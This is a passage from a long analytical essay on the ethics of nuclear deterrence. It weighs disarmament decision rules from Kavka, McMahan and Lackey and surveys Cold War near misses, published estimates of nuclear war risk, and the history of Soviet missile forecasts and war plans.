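**Minimize the chance of disaster.** Gregory Kavka, a philosopher at the University of California, thought neither of the other rules suited the problem. He proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle for a person who has no reliable figures for the probabilities or the losses but is confident about which are larger. Kavka argued that such a person should choose the policy with the lowest total chance of disaster. In the table, that policy is equivalence, which has a 9 percent chance of disaster compared with 30 percent for disarmament, even though its expected loss is more than three times as large.

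McMahan questioned whether someone who knows only the order of the probabilities could apply the rule. Deterrence certainly has the lower total if two things are true:

- War under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament.
- Domination under deterrence is no more likely than war after disarmament.

If the second is false, deterrence does better on one comparison and worse on the other, and the order alone does not show which difference is larger. McMahan thought the second might well be false, because he considered nuclear war very unlikely once one side had disarmed. Kavka's defenders could answer that a person might be confident about the totals without adding up their parts. A government could reasonably believe that deterrence was more likely to avoid both disasters while having only a vague idea of each probability.

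More seriously, the rule treats all disasters alike, so by its standard a 9 percent chance of extinction is better than a 10 percent chance of Soviet rule. That is hard to accept when extinction is plainly a far greater loss. The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. If limits on a country's foreign policy count as domination, disarmament looks much more dangerous than if only rule from Moscow counts.

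McMahan proposed a different rule, under which a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and that the policy's other bad effects do not outweigh the gain. On the invented figures, disarmament removes a 4 percent chance of two-sided war but adds 20 percentage points to the chance of domination, so it does not meet the rule's conditions. That doesn't show that deterrence is better, because the rule only describes when a trade is clearly worth making.

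Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still choose different policies. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, wrote in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* that if deterrence is such a dilemma, reasonable people can disagree about it and should respect each other's views.

### The replies to Lackey

*Philosophy and Public Affairs* printed two replies in the summer of 1983, Kavka's "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament" and "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament" by the political theorist Russell Hardin. Lackey answered both in "Disarmament Revisited" (1983). Two years later he still wrote that deterrence "stood condemned" on utilitarian grounds.

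Hardin's title named mutual disarmament, which was not among Lackey's three options. If both sides disarmed, neither would have a nuclear monopoly with which to threaten the other. But no government can choose mutual disarmament alone. It can only keep its weapons and negotiate, and if the talks fail, it runs the risks of deterrence. If mutual disarmament has an expected loss of 0.1 and the other figures are those in the table, holding out for a treaty is better than disarming alone only if the chance of getting one is above 78 percent. If the chance of war under equivalence is 1.5 percent instead of 4, a 38 percent chance of a treaty is enough. So the case for waiting depends on how dangerous deterrence is and how willing the Soviet Union is to sign.

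### Whether disarmament would prevent a nuclear attack

McMahan gave the fullest argument that disarmament would make nuclear war less likely. Under deterrence, both sides were building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles, which gave each a growing incentive to fire first. Research meant to make a country safer could make it less safe. Work on missile defenses had led to missiles with several warheads, which raised fears of a first strike. The example of the nuclear powers also encouraged other countries to build weapons. China's arsenal came partly from fear of the superpowers, India's program partly from fear of China, and Pakistan's from fear of India.

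If the United States disarmed, the Soviet Union would lose its main reason for a pre-emptive strike. A missile fired by mistake would still kill many people, but it would not set off a nuclear exchange. One objection is that the Soviet Union would attack to stop the Americans from rearming. McMahan replied that the Soviet Union would then have to destroy all American nuclear reactors, and that the worldwide fallout would deter it. This reply is weak, because the Soviet Union could attack weapons plants and laboratories instead, or threaten to attack if it saw signs of rearmament.

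The historical evidence is limited and mixed. Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But over the next four years, while only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not use them against the Soviet Union.

The dispute is partly about what counts as nuclear war. McMahan counted one or two strikes meant to force a surrender as a harm of domination, not as nuclear war. In the table, disarmament raises the chance of some nuclear attack from 4 percent to 5 percent and removes the chance of a two-sided war. On those figures, disarmament would make an attack more likely, as critics said, but would make nuclear war as McMahan defined it less likely.

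### How likely Soviet domination would be

McMahan assumed for the sake of argument that the Soviet leaders had aggressive designs. He conceded that disarmament would then make blackmail and domination more likely, perhaps significantly so, but he doubted that the Soviet Union would find blackmail attractive. Threats would almost certainly provoke the Americans to rearm and could frighten other countries into building arsenals. Even if a threat succeeded, Soviet forces would have to try to control a huge country whose people were united against communism. NATO's European members had a larger combined economy than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and with American help could afford enough conventional forces to defeat an invasion.

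These reassurances partly cancel the earlier ones. If the United States is ready to rearm, the Soviet Union has less to gain from blackmail, but the danger of a two-sided war returns, and so does the incentive to attack before the new weapons are ready. If the United States will never rearm, that war cannot happen, but the Soviet leaders have less to fear. A writer therefore cannot claim both that domination is unlikely because the United States would rearm and that a two-sided war is impossible because it would not.

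Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, thought deterrence was bound to fail if it went on long enough. But he also thought nuclear states could not reliably promise not to rearm during a conflict, so a failed attempt at disarmament might make a catastrophic war more likely. He recommended that Russia and the United States cut their forces to around 200 warheads each. McMahan's argument is also compatible with a small arsenal meant only to deter nuclear attack, because he compared disarmament with existing policy and not with every alternative.

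Rendall added that the term "national security" hides a conflict between generations. Disarmament might make people alive today less safe but benefit those born three hundred years from now. The best policy in the table may therefore depend on the period the probabilities cover.

McMahan acknowledged that his case would fail if the chance of war under deterrence was already very low, because disarmament could then reduce that chance only slightly but could greatly raise the chance of Soviet domination. Under the expected-value rule, too, the decision depends mainly on how likely nuclear war was.

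### When a tiny probability decides everything

The philosopher John Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, pointed out that even a small chance of a great disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, depending on how bad the disaster would be. McMahan considered it "of the utmost moral importance" that future generations exist. If extinction is, for example, a million times as bad as Soviet domination, then expected value has the awkward consequence that a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by two in a million is worth adopting even if it makes domination certain.

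Nobody can distinguish a chance of two in a million from no chance at all. The calculation is also easy to reverse. If disarmament might lead to a panicked rearmament that adds three in a million to the chance of extinction, the same reasoning supports deterrence. The decision then depends on the difference between two guesses, and all the better-supported figures, including the chance of Soviet rule, no longer affect it.

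Kavka's moral theory faces a similar objection. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he argued that utilitarian reasons override other moral reasons when "a great deal of utility is at stake". When nobody can calculate expected values, this condition requires only that some possible outcomes differ enormously in utility. Taken literally, the principle would apply to any catastrophe, however far-fetched. He narrowed it by requiring, among other things, that people would probably suffer serious injustices if the agent did not act, which excludes many fanciful cases.

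The objection is weaker against Lackey, whose argument did not depend on extinction or a tiny probability. He imagined a nuclear war whose effects on the climate killed 200 million people outside the United States, and he assumed that American drivers killed 20,000 people each year. Driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as the war. Deterrence therefore kills more people per year than driving, on average, unless it can last more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe, and Lackey thought nobody could honestly believe it would. Rendall similarly distinguished nuclear war from events that people can safely treat as impossible, such as monkeys typing *Hamlet* by chance. A weaker form of McMahan's argument also survives, because even if a large war did not end the species, it would leave fewer people in later generations, with worse lives.

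### Two evils without a common scale

John Finnis, a legal scholar, Joseph Boyle, a philosopher, and Germain Grisez, a theologian, rejected the whole method. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), they argued that nobody can justify or condemn deterrence by calling it the lesser or greater evil, because life, freedom and justice are different kinds of good and cannot be added up in a common unit. On this view, no number can measure how bad a war would be, including the loss of 30 in the table. Grisez had already argued in 1982, with Boyle's help, that it was rationally indefensible to call the deterrent a lesser evil.

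This weakens Lackey's argument as much as it weakens the case for deterrence. It also undermines the worst-outcome rule, which can't be applied without judging which outcome is worst. A government could still prefer a policy that lowered both dangers, as Eisenhower claimed firmness over Berlin would, because it would not have to weigh one danger against the other.

But people can rank two outcomes without a common unit for measuring them. Few would hesitate between a war that killed 5 billion people and a Soviet veto over Finland's foreign policy. Finnis and his co-authors could reply that this shows what people prefer and not what is rational, but it would be strange to say that so lopsided a choice can't be made rationally at all. Their objection is more convincing when the losses are closer, as with a war that kills a few million people and a harsh occupation that lasts for decades. In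 such cases, a ratio such as thirty to one may only reflect the writer's feelings.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez opposed deterrence for another reason. They started from the view that common morality requires the West to oppose the Soviets and also "excludes the intent to kill innocents," as quoted in The New York Review of Books. They argued that the deterrent could not be a bluff, so maintaining it involved a real intention to kill innocent people, which they held to be wrong whatever it prevented. They supported unilateral disarmament without expecting good results from it. Hanink explains in *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* that they accepted there might be no permissible way to carry out the duty to resist.

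Kavka agreed that if deterrence failed, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might even end the human race. But he denied that the intention to retaliate must therefore be wrong too. Like Lackey, he thought that a man who resolves to commit murder on some condition is wicked even if the condition is never met. But a government forms the intention to retaliate so that it will never have to act on it, and the intention may prevent an attack without harming anyone. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out.

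Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good person could not sincerely intend to retaliate, though a vengeful person could, because she would know that once the attack had come she would have conclusive reasons not to. By his reasoning, leaders who were both good and rational could form the intention that protected their country only by becoming less good or less rational.

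## How likely nuclear war was

Lackey's and McMahan's cases against deterrence both depended on how likely nuclear war was, but neither had a reliable figure. Engineers, statisticians and forecasters have since tried to estimate it. Because the United States and the Soviet Union never fired a nuclear weapon at each other, the estimates have to rely on crises, false alarms and informed opinion rather than a count of past wars. Their central figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

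### The odds in the Cuban crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles thirteen days after Kennedy learned of the sites. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, collected the participants' recollections of the danger in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. According to the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put them at about 1 in 100. McNamara left the White House one evening afraid that he might never see another Saturday night. But Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, said in 1987 that he and others "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

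Kennedy and Bundy may have been estimating different things. Kennedy spoke of war, which could have begun with an American invasion of Cuba and stayed conventional. If he put the chance of war at 40 percent and the chance that it would turn nuclear at one in ten, his estimate for nuclear war was 4 percent, much closer to Bundy's. But he ordered the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, so he was probably thinking of an attack on American cities.

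Bundy, Dillon and Kennedy's other advisers also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Dillon disliked the idea of invading but thought the government might have to. Hellman discounts the optimists because they did not know about the weapons. But Kennedy lacked information too, since he could not tell how badly Khrushchev wanted a settlement.

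### Four near misses

A *near miss* is an incident that could have led to nuclear war but did not. Four near misses from the Cold War come up often, and people disagree about how close each one came to causing a war.

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface near the blockade line. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A crew member later said that the submarine was stiflingly hot and out of contact with Moscow, and that the captain, thinking war might have begun, ordered the torpedo armed before others calmed him down. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, may have single-handedly stopped a Soviet nuclear attack.

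That story depends heavily on one man's memory. Arkhipov himself, in an account from 1997, said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane flew low overhead with its searchlights on and fired its guns nearby. He said the captain might have dived and prepared to attack. The accounts agree that the captain could have used the torpedo, but they disagree about how close he came to doing so. A nuclear explosion among American warships might well have led to a general war, but Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond.

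On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning center in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a simulation used for testing software had reached the live display. Fighter planes and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

American alarms had three levels, and officers would not brief the president and ask whether to launch until an alarm reached the third. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of no American alarm that had reached that level. The 1979 alarm stopped at the second.

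**The satellite alarm, 26 September 1983.** Sunlight on the sensors of Soviet satellites triggered a false warning that five missiles were on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had no hard evidence and was breaking procedure, but he distrusted the new system and thought it illogical to start a war with only five missiles.

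If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, Soviet radars would still have detected no missiles, and his superiors would have had to decide what to do. Barrett and colleagues therefore rank the incident below one in January 1995, when Russian radars mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase with the launch codes. The 1995 incident is the only case they know of in which a leader of either country explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false alarm.

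In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials feared it was cover for a real first strike. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. In 1990, the American president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles disagreed in 2020, arguing that Soviet commanders followed the exercise closely, understood what it was, and never prepared to strike first.

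Luisa Rodriguez gives two interpretations of such a record in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019). Either the world was lucky several times, or false alarms were common but unlikely to lead to war. She noticed that in many of the incidents, someone found no other sign of an attack and traced the alarm to a fault. She took this as weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

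The safeguards were weaker in a crisis, though. Barrett and colleagues explain that the American warning center gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that signs of an attack from any two could justify reporting one with high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty satellite could be enough to justify such a report, and a false alarm like the one in 1979 might have ended differently during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

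### Estimates from crises and alarms

Hellman looked for an existing estimate of how often deterrence would fail, found none, and published his own in 2008. He considered only one route to war, another crisis over Cuba, and multiplied four figures:

- 6 percent a year for an event that could start such a crisis, because he counted three in fifty years;
- one in three for the event leading to a crisis, because only the first did;
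- 10 to 50 percent for someone using a nuclear weapon in the crisis;
- a further chance that this would grow into full-scale war.

The first two figures multiply to 2 percent a year, the rate of one Cuban crisis in fifty years. The final result was 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, so the last figure must also have been about 10 to 50 percent. Hellman called the result a lower bound because he had left out every other route to war. That is correct only if his figures for this route are not too high, and the last two are judgments that can't be checked against any record.

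Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, later used a simpler argument to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war. A risk of 10 percent is almost surely too high, because the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years. He thought 0.1 percent was too low, because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war. That left 1 percent, or roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. The decades without nuclear war are evidence against 10 percent, but someone who believed in 0.1 percent would have expected them too, so Hellman's argument against the lower figure rests on intuition. He informally polled about a thousand people and most agreed with him, but they had no better evidence than he did.

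Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They drew a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could produce an accident. For a war to start this way, an alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the leader instead of dismissing it, and the leader has to launch. The United States recorded between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year from 1977 to 1983, and in some years two alarms reached the second level. Barrett and colleagues assumed that a crisis would most likely occur about once every fifty years and would last 13 to 30 days.

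They ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the ranges they thought credible. The median result was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

The leader's decision is the hardest step to estimate, because no leader has launched on a false alarm and only Yeltsin is known to have considered it. For such steps, the authors first treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely. After one case without a launch, this method still gives an average probability of one in three that the next case would end in a launch. Anyone who thinks that is much too high for a leader in peacetime should expect a lower total. The authors conceded that they had probably overestimated some steps, but they had also left out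 many possible failures. They advised readers to trust the ranges more than any single value.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, tried to estimate the chance of nuclear war over the whole Cold War, which he dated from 1945 to 1989. He used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in. For the Cuban crisis, he gave equal weight to Kennedy's odds and Bundy's, for a starting chance of 21 percent. Because neither side made a major attack and no war followed, he revised this to 11.5 percent. He then assumed that all the other Cold War crises combined were as dangerous as Cuba. Because they also ended peacefully, he lowered the chance for Cuba to 7.5 percent and put the chance for all the crises together at about 14 percent.

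To estimate the risk of war from accidents, Lundgren started with a list of twenty mishaps compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons. He doubled the number to allow for mishaps the Soviets kept secret, added further incidents and weighted them by how easily someone might have mistaken each for an attack. He gave false missile warnings the most weight, because leaders who planned to launch before the missiles landed had fifteen minutes or less to decide. He put the chance of war from all the Cold War mishaps at 35 percent. Including the crises raised his estimate to 44 percent, or 1.3 percent a year.

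That figure covers the crises and mishaps that happened. Lundgren made a second calculation for those that might have happened, including a conventional war in Europe that turned nuclear and a Cuban-style crisis in the years of fast missile warnings. The result was 61 percent, or 2.1 percent a year. The last severe crisis he counted was in 1973, and the first of the dangerous missile warnings came in 1979. He estimated that another Cuban crisis after the mid-1970s would have had a 37 percent chance of ending in nuclear war.

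Much of this depends on how Lundgren treated the 1983 alarm. He counted it as the one mishap that someone mistook for an attack, although Petrov had reported it as false, because Soviet equipment and procedures had failed and only a breach of the rules prevented the error from going further. Without that incident, the accident risk drops from 35 percent to 15 percent, and the combined risk falls to about 27 percent, or 0.7 percent a year. Leaving out the Soviet fears about Able Archer lowers the accident risk by less than two percentage points.

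Lundgren also halved or doubled each of his main assumptions. The 44 percent falls to 7 percent when all of them take the optimistic values and rises to 91 percent when all take the pessimistic ones. He insisted, fairly, that readers could not simply pick the end they liked, but the probabilities he assigned to each incident were largely his own judgments.

### Surveys and forecasts

Rodriguez combined studies, surveys and forecasts to estimate a 1.1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, and a 0.38 percent chance of one between the United States and Russia. The second figure matches the average of three estimates: 0.9 percent from Barrett and colleagues, 0.24 percent from a 2015 survey of fifty national security experts, and 0.01 percent from a 2018 exercise with *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The highest of these is ninety times the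 lowest. Rodriguez warned that her results were "deceptively precise".

Experts have also been too pessimistic before. In a survey that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, but none occurred. That does not prove the forecast wrong, since it left an 80 percent chance of no attack, but Barrett and colleagues suspected that the survey's design had inflated the estimates.

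In the largest recent survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 percent, according to Harvard Kennedy School, and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. Spread over 21 years, these come to about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. These estimates concern the present, not the Cold War, when the two sides had far more weapons and faced each other across a divided Germany.

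The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that measured how much skilled forecasters and subject experts disagreed, to gauge how uncertain their forecasts were. Disagreement is a useful warning, but forecasters who agree can still share a mistake if they have read the same few histories.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
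| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (median) |
| Lundgren, events that happened | Cold War crises and mishaps | 1.3% |
| Lundgren, events that might have happened | The same, plus conventional war turning nuclear | 2.1% |
| Rethink Priorities | War between the United States and Russia, as of 2019 | 0.38% |
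| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.24% |

Congress asked for an official review of methods for assessing the risk of nuclear war. In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a committee concluded that there was little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and it gave no estimate. It thought comparing the risks of different options might be more useful to a government than an estimate of the absolute risk.

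For example, in a model by Barrett and colleagues, the median risk of war falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to check an alarm. Moving the submarines could be worthwhile even if the 0.9 percent estimate is badly wrong. But someone choosing between nuclear war and Soviet domination also needs to know roughly how large the risk is. A policy that cuts the risk of war by two-thirds might justify a large concession if the risk is 2 percent a year, but hardly any concession if it is 0.02 percent.

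### Forty-four years without a war

The simplest evidence is that no nuclear war happened between 1945 and 1989. If the annual risk is constant, the chance of getting through 44 years without a nuclear war is one minus that risk, raised to the 44th power.

| Annual risk | Chance of 44 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 41% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

The record is strong evidence against the highest figures, and against the belief of the early 1950s that war was inevitable. It is little help in choosing among the lower figures. Peace was only one and a half times as likely with an annual risk of 0.1 percent as with one of 1 percent. A person who began by thinking those two figures equally likely should end up favoring the lower one by just 60 to 40. Peace would have to last about 254 years to raise those odds to ten to one.

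The risk of nuclear war varied over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. The overall chance of survival depends only on the total risk, however it was spread. If the Cuban crisis carried a 20 percent chance of war and every other day of the Cold War was safe, the chance of survival was 80 percent, the same as with a steady risk of about 0.5 percent a year. The spread matters for policy, because a government that could avoid one such crisis would remove much of the danger.

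Another difficulty is that only survivors can study the record. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive today would find no war in the record, whether the annual risk had been 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so the absence of war would not be evidence of safety. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

The effect is much weaker if a war leaves survivors, as even the worst famine estimates imply. Historians in Argentina or New Zealand could have written about a war in 1962. Without correcting for the effect, 44 years of peace are about nine times as likely at an annual risk of 0.1 percent as at 5 percent. If a war would have left only two-fifths as many people to look back, and we correct for this by giving every possible observer equal weight, the peaceful record still favors the lower risk by about four to one. The record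 would be no evidence about the risk only if a war would have killed everyone.

This effect also cannot explain why nobody used one or two nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the Middle East, because nearly everyone would have survived such an attack and remembered it.

### Whether the world was lucky

The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that the superpowers were never close to a major war. "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons" (1988) argued that the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter them, even without nuclear weapons. Both had come out of that war with most of what they wanted, and Soviet doctrine favored revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West. In Mueller's view, leaders looked for a way out of crises because they dreaded any large war.

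The end of the Cuban crisis supports him. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way to accept that trade publicly if Khrushchev held out. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy decided not to attack the missile site, though he and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack if this happened.

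In *How Dangerous?* (2020), Gavin, a historian critical of nuclear alarmism, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since that crisis. If he is right, the alarms of 1979 and 1983 were much less important. But he also admits that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war," so a skeptic can't be sure that the cause was dependable.

Many strategists agree with Mueller that the risk of war was low but credit nuclear weapons for it. The historical record doesn't show who is right. Lundgren tried to estimate what share of general wars nuclear threats had prevented, starting from an even guess of 50 percent. He raised his estimate to 65 percent after accounting for sixty-six years without such a war, but his 95 percent interval ran from 0.5 percent to 99.94 percent. Western disarmament would have removed little protection against war if Mueller is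 right, but it would have removed the main reason war was unlikely if the strategists are right.

Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear weapons, argues that optimists undercount luck. "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017) argues that analysts too readily credit good management when a crisis ends well. Pelopidas calls an outcome lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control, or if it came about because control failed. Petrov is a clear example, since the right answer came from an officer who broke the Soviet system's rules. The submarine is another, since Kennedy, however cautious, could not manage the risk from a torpedo he did not know about. Secrecy makes luck harder to count, because historians know only about the incidents that governments have disclosed.

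This is a strong reply to the claim that careful leaders kept the danger small. Mueller's argument is about deliberate war, but leaders who dread war can still end up in one by accident. On the day Kennedy held back over Cuba, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could have fired without anyone else's approval.

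But luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of near misses grows. Phillips guessed that each mishap might have had a 1 percent chance of causing nuclear war, or even 10 percent. The chance of getting through forty independent mishaps without war is 67 percent if each carries a 1 percent risk, but only 1.5 percent if each carries a 10 percent risk. Each newly discovered near miss reveals a danger people did not know about, but also another case in which someone checked the evidence or refused to act. If the people in these incidents nearly always hesitated, their reluctance was a safeguard, even though no procedure required it.

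### A defensible range

A reasonable range for the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War is 0.1 to 2 percent a year, or 4 to 59 percent over the full 44 years. Higher figures are possible, but at 5 percent a year the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been only about one in ten. A figure below 0.1 percent a year implies that all the crises and alarms together carried less than a 4 percent risk. Someone who accepts Bundy's odds for Cuba and Mueller's view of everything else could believe that. But a 10 percent risk in the Cuban crisis alone averages 0.24 percent a year over the period.

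These figures estimate the total chance of war, while the break-even ratio requires the chance that firmness *added*. A Western government could have avoided some of the danger from crises, which Lundgren put at 14 percent, by giving way over Berlin or Cuba. Giving way would have done less to reduce the 35 percent he attributed to accidents, many of which came from keeping missiles and bombers on alert. One side would have had to take its forces off alert or disarm to remove most of that danger.

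If we count lives as Lackey does, almost every probability in the range favors disarmament. His ratio is fifteen deaths in a two-sided war for every death in a one-sided attack. Deterrence therefore leads to more deaths on average whenever the chance of a two-sided war is above one in fifteen, even if disarmament makes a one-sided attack certain. A one-in-fifteen chance over 44 years is an annual risk of about 0.16 percent. Lackey's ratio fits the large arsenals of the 1980s better than those of the late 1940s, and his count leaves out American rearmament and Soviet rule without an attack. How much Soviet rule would change the result depends on how likely it was and how long it would have lasted.

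## What became of the Soviet threat

Anyone who weighed nuclear war against Soviet rule had to forecast how strong the Soviet Union would become, what its leaders would do with that strength, and how long their rule would last. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and historians have since read many of its records and its allies' records, so we can now compare all three forecasts with what happened.

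### The missile gap

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. Most of the figures below come from *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff. The three 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

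| Forecast | Date it was for | Missiles or launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Air force, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 200 | 4 |
| CIA, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 4 |
| Army and navy, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 | 4 |
| Air force, December 1960 | Mid-1964 | Up to 950 | About 209 |
| All agencies except the air force, October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |

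The August 1960 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, helps explain the early errors. The agencies had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the test range, so they reasoned from what Soviet planners ought to want. They calculated how many missiles a first salvo would need to cripple American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. They sketched three possible Soviet programs, and each agency picked the one it found most plausible. The army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were dismissing the direct evidence as insufficient when much of it was negative. If analysts look for launch sites and find none, that is some evidence that few exist.

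Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. That September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The air force still estimated about 50. Soviet leaders had built only a token force of their first, cumbersome missile and were waiting for a better one.

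The mistake was dangerous because it suggested that the United States was running out of time. In December 1960 air force intelligence warned that over the next two years the Soviet Union might sense an advantage and force the United States to choose between war and retreat. The Cuban missile crisis came within those two years, but Holloway thinks Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba largely to make up for Soviet weakness, and Khrushchev was the one who backed down.

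Analysts then underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would build. They assumed that its leaders would be satisfied with a few hundred, since that was enough to deter an attack, although the United States itself was building more than a thousand. They had also badly underestimated the medium-range missiles, most of which could reach only Western Europe, and so had understated the danger to the allies while exaggerating the danger to American cities. In early 1960 they expected about 250 medium-range launchers, but there were 709 by 1964.

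In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a panel of outside critics known as Team B write a rival estimate. *From the Archive* (2025), which defends Team B, reprints the panel's complaint that the official estimates from 1962 to 1975 had consistently understated the scope of Soviet programs. The complaint was correct about missile numbers in the 1960s, but Team B's own forecasts overshot. It expected the Soviets to have 500 of the new Backfire bombers by 1984, and they had 235. It also said Soviet leaders might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly, but ten years later Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

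The United States kept its lead in warheads throughout. In 1980 it had 9,200 on strategic missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union had 6,000. Team B's supporters worried more about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which might allow them to destroy American missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the result of such an attack was so uncertain that the ability to attempt it probably had no political value.

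The hawks, who wanted to resist Soviet power even at a high risk of war, correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would become able to devastate the United States. But it never gained the decisive lead that many of them also predicted.

### Soviet aims in Europe

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, many Western leaders thought Germany would be next. In December, American intelligence agencies wrote that they could not rule out that the Soviet Union had already decided on general war. The Czech émigré historian Karel Kaplan later seemed to confirm these fears. He reported, based on an interview with a former Czechoslovak defense minister, that Stalin had summoned the East European leaders to Moscow in January 1951 and told them to prepare an invasion of Western Europe.

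Lunak (2001), a historian who worked in the archives of the Warsaw Pact countries, describes better evidence. A transcript of the Moscow meeting drafted by Romania's armed forces minister seems to confirm that Stalin was preparing for defense. The Polish army's 1951 war plan assumed a Western invasion and dealt with fighting on Polish soil. Czechoslovak exercises almost never went beyond the country's borders.

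The plans became offensive after Stalin's death, when Soviet strategists came to believe that the side that seized the initiative would win a nuclear war. A 1964 plan that Lunak found in Prague called for Czechoslovak and Soviet troops to capture Lyon on the ninth day. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* notes that the plan assumed NATO had struck first. That is weak evidence of peaceful intent, since general staffs commonly write their plans as responses to an enemy attack. Other Warsaw Pact documents published by the National Security Archive include plans to use nuclear weapons first, ostensibly to pre-empt the West. Soviet commanders following such plans could have launched an unprovoked strike if they had mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack.

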